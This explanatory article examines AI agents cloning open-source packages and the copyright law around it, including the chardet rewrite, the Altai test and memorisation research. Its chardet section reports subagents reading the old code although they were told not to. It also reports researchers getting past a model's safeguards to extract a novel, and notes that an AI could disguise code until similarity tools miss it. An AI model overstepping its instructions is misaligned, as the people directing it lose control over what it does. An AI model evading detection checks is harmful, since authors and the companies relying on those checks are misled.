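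Carlini says the compiler cannot yet replace a real one. The programs it produces run more slowly than those from GCC, the standard free compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. It calls GCC for one part of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that part was almost twice the permitted size. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini wrote none of the compiler by hand, but spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback that the agents relied on.

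Carlini called the result a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. Antirez, the creator of the Redis database, doubted the method and asked why the agents had not received the processor documentation. Carlini gave the agents a general description and used tests instead of a detailed specification, with no separate analyst. His experiment is therefore better evidence about how much code agents can write than about Malus's two-agent procedure.

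Nolan said at FOSDEM that models had perhaps become powerful enough for large-scale cloning only in the previous six months. Carlini's earlier attempts support this. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was the first model to write a compiler that passed large test suites, and Opus 4.6 was the first whose compiler could handle big programs.

Both projects cost about 20 cents a line, nearly 600 times what Malus charges for a 35-character line. Models have become cheaper since then, and small packages are easier than compilers and need less checking per line. Even so, Malus cannot be paying for nearly as much review and repair at its published price.

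### The claim about 90 per cent of open source

In the abstract for their talk, Ayrey and Nolan ask what it means that today's agents can recreate 90 per cent of the open-source supply chain (all the outside code that programs depend on) in seconds. They give no source for the figure and do not explain what they counted.

It might be roughly right as a share of packages, since registries such as npm contain a huge number of tiny ones, but it cannot be right as a share of code. The supply chain also includes databases, compilers and the Linux kernel, which alone has tens of millions of lines. Carlini's agents took two weeks to write one compiler.

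The claim of "in seconds" can also be true only for very small packages. At 100 tokens a second, a model can write about 100 lines in ten seconds if it makes no mistakes and tests nothing. The two Anthropic projects used about 1,000 tokens for each finished line, because the agents also had to plan, review and repair. At that rate, a single agent would need nearly three hours for a 1,000-line package. A simple package should take far less time, but probably more than a few seconds.

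Agents have improved since January, so they can now recreate a larger share of open-source packages, but nobody seems to have tested a representative sample. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could draw 500 npm packages at random, have agents clone each one, then run the original tests on the clones. Weighting the packages by downloads would show whether agents can also clone the most widely used ones.

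The abstract also promised a demonstration of large-scale cloning. The talk contained several single examples and the launch of a website.

### From one package to a whole manifest

Ayrey raised this objection himself on stage, saying that a few one-off packages were a long way from cloning an entire software bill of materials (SBOM), the full inventory of a program's components. Nolan replied that he had it working and invited the audience to upload a package.json file, but he did not show a finished order. An SBOM should also include indirect dependencies, which a package.json file usually leaves out.

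The site's testimonials include jobs of 847 and 2,341 packages, but the customers are fictional. The site allows up to 50 packages per order, so the larger job would have needed 47 orders. It also limits the size and type of software it accepts, so 404 Media's statement that Malus will clone "any piece of software you give" it is too broad.

Malus has not explained how it processes a whole manifest, but it could work like this:

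1. The software chooses an exact version of each package, because a manifest often gives only a range.
2. It starts a separate analyst agent for each package.
3. It passes each specification to its own builder agent.
4. It gives the clones the original package names, so that the customer's program can find them.

The jobs are separate, so they can all run at the same time. Fifty packages would then take about as long as the slowest one, provided the model provider accepts enough requests at once. An order of 50 small packages could plausibly finish within minutes, which is the main reason to take large-scale cloning seriously.

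Making the clones work together is harder. React, for example, is a popular JavaScript package for building user interfaces, and a second package, React DOM, displays them in a browser. The two communicate through an undocumented internal object whose name includes a warning not to use it. If separate agents clone the packages from their documentation, each will have to invent its own connection, and the two are unlikely to match. One agent could write both packages, but Malus.sh would first have to detect that they need to be built together.

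If a program fails after a customer installs 50 clones, finding the cause could take longer than making them. Carlini had a similar problem when his agents tried to compile Linux. They all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. He solved this by compiling most of the files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If Linux still worked, the fault was not in that selection.

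A customer could do the same by restoring half of the original packages and running the program again. If the fault disappears, at least one of the clones they replaced is involved, and repeating this narrows the search. Finding a single bad clone among 50 would take about six rounds. React and React DOM would take more work because the customer would have to restore both originals at once, since either clone would probably fail alongside the other original.

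## Whether the clone copies the original: training data, similarity and copyright law

Whether a clone infringes copyright does not depend on how well it works. In an American court, the owner of the original package would have to prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected expression from the package. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts usually infer it from the defendant's access to the original and from similarities between the two works. The owner must also show that the similarities are substantial and involve parts that copyright protects.

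Independent creation is a complete defence to copyright infringement. A clean room provides evidence of independent creation, but the law does not require one. Dan Blanchard, who rewrote chardet with Claude Code, quotes antirez's description of the clean-room method as "just an optimization in case of litigation".

A customer who sincerely believes that Malus's barrier prevents copying is still liable for distributing a clone that contains copied expression, though a court may award lower damages against an innocent infringer. Copying can infringe even when it is unconscious. In 1976 a federal judge held that George Harrison had infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord", while accepting that Harrison had not meant to copy it. A builder agent that reproduces code from its training data raises much the same problem.

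### How courts filter out the functional parts

The leading test for software comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1992. A programmer Altai had hired from Computer Associates copied about 30 per cent of an Altai program from his former employer's code. Altai's managers learned of this when Computer Associates sued. They then had eight other programmers, who had no access to the old code, rewrite the copied parts over about six months. Altai paid $364,444 in damages for the first version, but the court found that the rewritten version did not infringe.

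To compare the programs, the court used three steps:

1. Abstraction: describe the original at several levels, from its individual lines of code up to its general purpose.
2. Filtration: at each level, remove the ideas, anything in the public domain, and anything that efficiency, compatibility or normal programming practice dictates.
3. Comparison: look for what remains in the other program, and consider how important it is to the original.

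Filtration would remove almost all of left-pad, because padding text is an idea, callers depend on the argument order, and there are only a few sensible ways to add a character repeatedly. Even a clone with nearly the same ten lines might not infringe. A larger package such as Lodash has more code that could survive filtration, including the way it divides work among internal functions.

The public function names are a special case, because a clone has to copy them. Google copied about 11,500 lines of Java declarations, which name functions and list their arguments, so that programmers could use familiar commands on Android. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that this was fair use, without deciding whether copyright covers such lines. Blanchard cites the decision as a fallback argument for chardet. The decision may help Malus less, because the Court gave weight to Google's use of the declarations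 in a new kind of product, whereas a Malus clone replaces the original in the same programs.

Copying even a very small amount of code can be enough to infringe copyright. In the same dispute, a jury found that Google had infringed Oracle's copyright by copying nine lines from a function called rangeCheck, although Oracle's code ran to millions of lines. An appeals court upheld that finding.

### What the builder may remember

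Malus promises on its website that its AI has never seen the original source code. At best, this is true of the text in the builder's context. Commercial models learn to program from huge amounts of public code, which includes many copies of popular packages in their own repositories, in forks, and in other projects. No court appears to have decided whether training a model counts as access by its user. It would be odd if training did not count, since the original author's expression can reach the clone through it.

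Access alone does not prove copying, so it also matters how often models reproduce what they have seen. Weiwei Xu, Kai Gao and colleagues tested this for code in *LiCoEval* (2025) by giving 14 models the opening of a function, with its name and description, and asking for the rest. They counted a result as a match only if it was so close to existing open-source code that it was unlikely to have been written independently. Even the best models produced matches 0.88 to 2.01 per cent of the time, and most could not give the correct licence for the code, especially when it was copyleft.

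This is a fairly close comparison, because a builder agent also works from function names and descriptions. At a rate of 1 per cent, a clone of Lodash's 300 or so functions would contain about three close matches. The true number could be much higher or lower, because the models tested are old and Lodash is far better known than most of the code in the test.

Models can also store much longer works. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave commercial models the start of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. After the researchers bypassed its safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 4 per cent before it refused to continue. These experiments were designed to extract the text, unlike a builder's instructions, and a software package changes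 with every release, unlike a novel. But they show that a model can retain more than general lessons from its training.

Blanchard ran a similar test with chardet, asking Claude to describe the library's internal design from memory, without web searches or access to files. Claude correctly explained how the old code used two tables to check whether a sequence of bytes was valid, and how it chose between encodings that both passed. But it got the class hierarchy and a formula wrong, left out several components, and invented names such as ME_ONE for states that are only numbers in the real code. At least in that test, Claude could describe much of the design accurately but could not reproduce the source. This is only partly reassuring for copyright, because a program's detailed structure can also be protected expression.

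A researcher could separate memory from other causes of similarity by training two models on the same data, except that one model's data would leave out chardet and all its copies, forks and translations. Both models would then build the library many times from the same specification. If the clones from the model that had seen chardet were closer to the original, memory would explain the difference. Any similarity in the other model's clones would have to come from the specification or the task itself. A company that used the model trained without chardet could argue convincingly that none of the original code had reached its clone through training, though it would still have to check the specification.

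Training a leading model from scratch for each order would cost far more than any package is worth. A cheaper experiment would take packages that first appeared after a model's training ended and compare their clones with clones of older packages of similar size. This would be less exact, because new packages often borrow old code. Another option is to leave whole categories of code out of the training data. The BigCode project trained its 2023 model StarCoder on source files it had identified as permissively licensed, which should exclude most AGPL packages. However, programmers sometimes paste copyleft code into projects with permissive licences, and StarCoder is much weaker than current models.

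### The chardet rewrite

The rewrite of chardet is the best-documented case of an AI rewrite that changed a licence. Mark Pilgrim wrote the library in 2006 by translating Mozilla's C++ code into Python. It was licensed under the LGPL, a milder form of copyleft that lets proprietary programs use a library but requires modified versions of the library itself to stay under the same terms. Blanchard took over maintenance in 2012. Python's developers considered adding chardet to the standard library in 2015, but the licence prevented it. According to *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026), Blanchard wrote in 2021 that he would change the licence if he could.

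Blanchard also wanted a faster program. Version 5.2.0 correctly identified 65 per cent of his test files and processed 55 files a second. Version 6.0.0 correctly identified 88 per cent but processed only 11 files a second, because each new language added detectors that had to examine every byte.

He began the rewrite in late February 2026 with a list of requirements typed on his phone. The new version had to keep the public interface and the name, run faster, and contain no code based on the GPL or LGPL. Claude Code started from an empty repository, with instructions not to look at the old code. The work took five days. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) dates version 7.0.0 to 2 March and describes it as an MIT-licensed rewrite, 41 times as fast as version 6.0.0.

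Pilgrim soon objected on the project's issue tracker. He argued that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, because modified LGPL code has to stay under the LGPL. He said that calling the new version a complete rewrite made no difference, since they had had "ample exposure" to the original and had not worked in a clean room. He added that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

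Blanchard replied that a clean room is only one way to show that a work is independent. He said that he had started with no access to the old source tree, and had designed and reviewed every part of the result. He later published a fuller account based on the transcripts of his sessions with Claude. On the first day, he had blocked two attempts by one of Claude's subagents (helpers that handle smaller tasks) to look through the old repository, but Claude had read old code on other occasions.

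| Date | What Claude read | How it happened | What it used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | A file that groups encodings by era | Blanchard asked for it | The groups |
| 25 February | A training script and a table of languages | Blanchard asked for both | Character substitutions, and which encodings suit which languages |
| 26 February | The opening file of versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | Blanchard had asked for a speed comparison | Names and types of arguments |
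| 27 February | All 567 lines of the main detector file, and the opening file of version 6.0.0 | Subagents decided to read them | A threshold, a table of encoding names and some default behaviour |

His first reply was therefore wrong about access to the old code. Claude's reading of the main detector file on 27 February is the most serious instance, because that file contains design patterns that came from Mozilla. But Claude had written and committed the new detection engine two days earlier, and it used the file only to make the new version accept old arguments. The transcripts don't show Claude reading the files that do most of the detection, although they were in its training data.

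Blanchard says he wrote most of the code that Claude read. Git, which records a project's changes, attributes 510 of the detector file's 567 lines to him and 32 to Pilgrim. But Git credits a line to the last person who changed it. If Blanchard had renamed a variable in one of Pilgrim's lines, Git would list the line as his, even if the rest of it was still as Pilgrim wrote it. His finding that version 7.0.0 has no lines by Pilgrim has the same problem, since a close paraphrase of the whole program could also produce that result.

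### What the similarity scores measure

Blanchard compared the versions with two tools that teachers use to detect plagiarism. JPlag turns each program into a series of tokens that represent its structure, ignoring names and layout, and looks for long runs of matching tokens. (These are not the tokens that language models process.) Copydetect compares short fingerprints of the code, file by file.

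| Versions compared | JPlag average | JPlag maximum | Copydetect average | Copydetect maximum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% | 93.75% | 100% |
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% | 71.78% | 99.94% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% | 67.35% | 100% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% | 59.21% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |

The most widely quoted figure, 0.04 per cent, makes the new version look more independent than it should. If m tokens match in programs of lengths a and b, the numbers in the table fit these formulas:

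average = 2m / (a + b)

maximum = m / (length of the shorter program)

Version 6.0.0 is far longer than version 7.0.0 because it includes about 280,000 lines of generated language data. Even if every token in version 7.0.0 had matched, the average would have been only about 3 per cent. The same effect appears in the table for versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0, which have an average of 3.30 per cent even though 6.0.0 kept the detection code from 5.2.0.

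The maximum of 1.30 per cent is a fairer figure but still very low. It comes from three matches totalling 47 tokens. One is a block of import statements, another sets up command-line options, and the last is a false match between a list of language codes and some unrelated variables. Copydetect's 59 per cent is for a three-line file that many Python packages have, so it is no more alarming. Copydetect also found more substantial overlaps in two places, a method of counting zero bytes and a table of equivalent encodings. Blanchard argues that both largely follow from the task.

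Low similarity scores rule out wholesale copying of the text, but the code could still be derived from the original in other ways. Corbet notes that a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would score low, yet most people would call it a derived work. An AI could also restructure code within the same language until the tools detected no similarity.

Comparing the two designs therefore provides better evidence. The old version ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each keeping its own running score as it read the bytes. Version 7.0.0 passes the text through 12 stages that rule out encodings one after another, and scores the remaining candidates with a different statistical method. Blanchard also found similar techniques in detectors from Google and Firefox that don't share chardet's code. Version 7.0.0 doesn't keep the original's design, as a translation normally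 would. Blanchard chose the comparisons himself, but he published the code and transcripts, so critics can check them.

PHALUS scores each clone's similarity to the original and, by default, flags anything above 0.70. Its README does not explain how the score is calculated, but a threshold that high can miss a lot of copying. Chardet 3.0.0 was an ordinary update of version 2.3.0, and everyone agrees that it was still under the LGPL, yet JPlag scored the pair at 0.37 and 0.44, both below that threshold. A clone could also contain a copied function like rangeCheck and score close to zero.

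The threshold can also cause false alarms. Two people who write left-pad independently may produce almost the same program, because a program that small can be written in only a few ways. A flag is a reason for someone to read the matching passages and check whether they contain protected expression.

Users can set a stricter limit, such as 0.50, when they check finished clones. But the score becomes less informative if a user keeps rerunning the builder until a clone passes, because this selects for clones that look different, and a well-disguised copy would score as well as an independent program. A careful company would keep every attempt and its score.

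### How the chardet dispute developed

Beasley (2026), who maintains the chardet package for the Linux distribution Fedora, asked Fedora's legal mailing list what to do about the new licence. Richard Fontana, who works at Red Hat and co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, replied that he had seen no persuasive argument that version 7.0.0 was a copy or a derivative work. In a later statement, which Willison quoted on 27 March, Fontana added that, as far as he knew, nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any protected expression that survived from earlier versions. In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker thought Fontana's copyright analysis was probably right.

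Fontana's opinion matters because he helped write the licence that Pilgrim invoked. By Fontana's reasoning, Pilgrim could not win a lawsuit just by showing that Blanchard and Claude had both been exposed to the original, as he did. He would also have to identify protected material from it in the new code.

Other specialists were more cautious. The Software Freedom Conservancy is an American charity that supports free-software projects and enforces copyleft licences. Its policy fellow Bradley Kühn, posting as bkuhn, said that he was leading an analysis of the case that would take a long time, and that anyone using chardet commercially should call their lawyer. The German lawyer Chan-jo Jun, whose conference talk Blanchard summarises, said that textual similarity mattered less than whether the architecture had survived. He conceded that a rewrite with a really new architecture might be lawful.

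Some critics objected mainly to the name. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* calls it a mistake to publish the rewrite under the same name, in the same repository and on the same registry page. Blanchard agrees that a new name would have avoided most of the argument. He kept the old one so that users of chardet, which has more than 130 million downloads a month, would get the faster version automatically. Automatic updating is a reasonable benefit, but it also gave people who had chosen an LGPL library a different program under different terms.

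On 24 March, Blanchard changed the licence again, from MIT to zero-clause BSD (0BSD), which requires no attribution. According to chardet's changelog, the change also applies to all earlier 7.x releases. It addressed Fontana's doubt about whether anyone could own AI-written code and so attach conditions to it. It did not resolve Pilgrim's separate objection, because if version 7.0.0 is a derivative work, 0BSD is no more valid than MIT.

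As of early December 2026, Pilgrim did not appear to have sued, and no court appeared to have ruled on this kind of AI-assisted rewrite. The Conservancy does not seem to have published its analysis of chardet. The rewrite remains available, so Blanchard's position has prevailed in practice, mostly because nobody has challenged it in court.

A Malus order would be easier to defend than Blanchard's chardet rewrite if, as the site claims, no agent reads the source code, because Claude read several old chardet files. It would be harder to defend in other respects. Blanchard deliberately chose a new design, spent days reviewing the code, and published the evidence. A Malus customer gets a specification and a clone, with no record of the builder's work and no known similarity report. If the builder reproduced the original's design from its training data, nobody would have a reason to change it.

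A private clone is also much harder to detect than a published one. Pilgrim could read chardet 7.0.0 because Blanchard published it. The author of an npm package will probably never learn that a company replaced the package inside a closed product. An author who did find out would need to register the copyright before suing over an American work. The risk of a lawsuit may therefore be low even for a clone that infringes.

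### Who owns the clone

American copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held in 2025 that a computer scientist could not register a picture with his AI system listed as its only author. *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal. Chardet's first release under the MIT license coincidentally came out the same day.

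The case does not decide what happens when a person and an AI system both contribute. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that ordinary prompts do not give a person enough control to count as the author of the output. A person can still own what they add, such as their own edits or a creative arrangement. Blanchard wrote requirements for chardet 7 and directed many rounds of changes, so he might own parts of it, though it is hard to say which.

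A Malus customer provides only a list of package names and a payment, so probably nobody owns the copyright in the clone unless someone at Malus edits the code.

MalusCorp-0 then has little effect, because nobody needs permission to use code without an owner. The customer gets roughly the freedom that Malus advertises, unless the clone contains protected material from the original, in which case it can infringe even though nobody owns the clone itself.

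The customer also gets no exclusive rights to the AI-written parts of the clone. If it published the source code, competitors and the maintainers of the original package could copy those parts freely. A company that buys a clone to protect its proprietary product should therefore keep the clone's source code secret or have people rewrite enough of it to hold copyright in their changes.

The lack of ownership causes more trouble for open-source developers, because a copyleft licence works only if someone owns the code and can enforce the conditions. If a project consists entirely of unedited AI output, anyone might be able to take it without following the GPL. PHALUS puts its clones under the MIT licence by default, whose attribution requirement may be unenforceable for the same reason. It also offers the Unlicense and CC0, which suit AI-written code better because they give up rights instead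 of imposing conditions.

Copyright may still protect work made with AI. *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes social media users who tell the makers of popular AI videos that they will copy the work because it has no copyright. The users can't be sure of that without knowing how much a person contributed. Most commercial software now mixes human and AI-written code, and outsiders usually can't tell which lines are which.

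### The European position

European law reaches similar results on function and authorship. Under EU rules on software, copyright does not protect the ideas and principles behind a program or its interfaces. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's highest court held that copyright does not cover a program's functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files. World Programming had bought copies of the SAS software, studied how they behaved, and written a program that ran the same scripts. The court also confirmed that a lawful user may observe and test a program to work out its ideas, even if the licence forbids this. A European analyst agent could therefore run the original and record its behaviour.

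The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) explains that copyright applies only to the implementation of a program and that only a natural person can be its author. It lists the UK and Ireland as outliers. When a computer generates a work without a human author, both countries treat the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. Under such a rule, Malus or its customer might own a clone that has no owner in the United States.

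Training exposure could be a bigger problem in Europe. In November 2025, a court in Munich held OpenAI liable because its models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and reproduced them after simple prompts. The court treated the memorised lyrics inside the model as copies. If other courts apply this reasoning to code, a model that has memorised a package could infringe before anyone asks it for a clone. But this was a lower court's decision, and lyrics are more obviously creative than most functions.

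### Whether cheap cloning should stay lawful

The copyright lawyer Meredith Rose thinks the method is lawful under current rules. The case for her view is strong if the clone shares only the original's behaviour and interface. Free software has also benefited from the freedom to copy a program's behaviour. GNU, the project that produced the GPL, began as a replacement for Unix, and some of its contributors had seen the code they were replacing. A rule against Malus's method could therefore have blocked their work on GNU.

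Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, reaches a similar practical conclusion about training. In a comment that Blanchard quotes, he does not recommend rejecting AI-written programs on legal grounds if someone has verified that they have little similarity to other works. Many Malus clones may never have been checked for similarity, which would exclude them.

Opponents compare the process to automatic translation. A Slashdot commenter described the two agents as compilers, one turning the source code into a specification and the other turning the specification back into code. American law defines a translation as a derivative work, and translating through an intermediate language does not change that. By this argument, the barrier between the agents is irrelevant because the specification carries everything of value across it.

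The comparison to compilation fits some specifications much better than others. A compiler preserves the steps of a particular program, while a good specification should describe only its results. No one appears to have tested whether the analyst's specifications do this. One way would be to give the analyst two packages with the same behaviour but very different code. If the two specifications came out the same, the programmers' individual choices would not have reached them. If one described a loop and the other a table, some of those choices would have passed into the specifications.

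A broader version of the objection is that everything a language model writes is derivative, because the model learned from other people's work. On this theory, even a model's answer to a cooking question would infringe the copyright in chardet and in nearly everything else online. American courts have so far been reluctant to accept this. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a federal judge in 2023 dismissed a claim that all of a model's outputs infringed the authors' books, because the authors had not identified any output that resembled their books.

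The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* takes a position between these views. It advises developers not to assume that AI tools are "copyright-washing-machines". It treats the effect of training as undecided, but distinguishes training from what a user puts into a session. If someone points an AI tool at a copyleft codebase and asks for a change, the change has to carry the project's licence. The advice is about contributions to existing projects and does not directly cover new programs, but it suggests that an analyst that reads the source code takes a greater risk than one that reads only a README.

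Ayrey and Nolan's argument about cost still applies even if every Malus clone is lawful. Developers chose their licences when a clean room took months of work, so they could reasonably expect most companies to follow the AGPL or pay for another licence rather than rewrite a package. If a rewrite costs a few dollars, the same legal rule gives developers much less protection, although no legislature has decided to reduce it.

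Blanchard agrees that the fall in cost is disruptive to copyleft, but argues that AI has only made an old legal method available to individuals as well as big companies. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) goes further and argues that cheap clones make copyright protection for commercial software effectively pointless. Its main example is ArtCraft, a company whose chief executive, Brandon Thomas, used Claude to write free replacements for seven Adobe programs, though these are early versions with many gaps. Guadamuz (2026), in *Recreating Adobe*, notes that it is unclear how much of the code Claude wrote and how much Thomas directed. Large software companies have more money for lawsuits than most open-source maintainers, so the first important ruling may well come from a case about cloned commercial software.

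In 1984, Congress created a ten-year right in the layouts of computer chips because competitors could photograph a chip and reproduce it for a small fraction of the original cost. The law lets competitors study a chip and use what they learn in their own original layouts. A similar right for software might cover a program's detailed behaviour for a few years.

Such a right would be hard to limit. If it protected Lodash from Malus, it would probably also protect Photoshop from free alternatives and stop people from writing compatible replacements for old programs. Small developers could seldom afford to enforce it, while large companies could use it against open-source projects. A narrower rule could require companies to disclose AI-made clones and credit the originals. This would restore some recognition for maintainers, but it would not pay them or bring back the duty to share source code.

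Some projects are changing their licences. In November 2026, the developers of Asahi Linux, which runs on Apple computers, announced that they were moving all their repositories to the GPL after finding what they considered AI-assisted licence laundering, as Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports. The Conservancy also recommends copyleft as the safest choice while the law is unsettled. The GPL gives Asahi's developers a stronger claim against anyone who feeds their code to an AI tool and publishes a modified version, but not against someone who writes an independent program.
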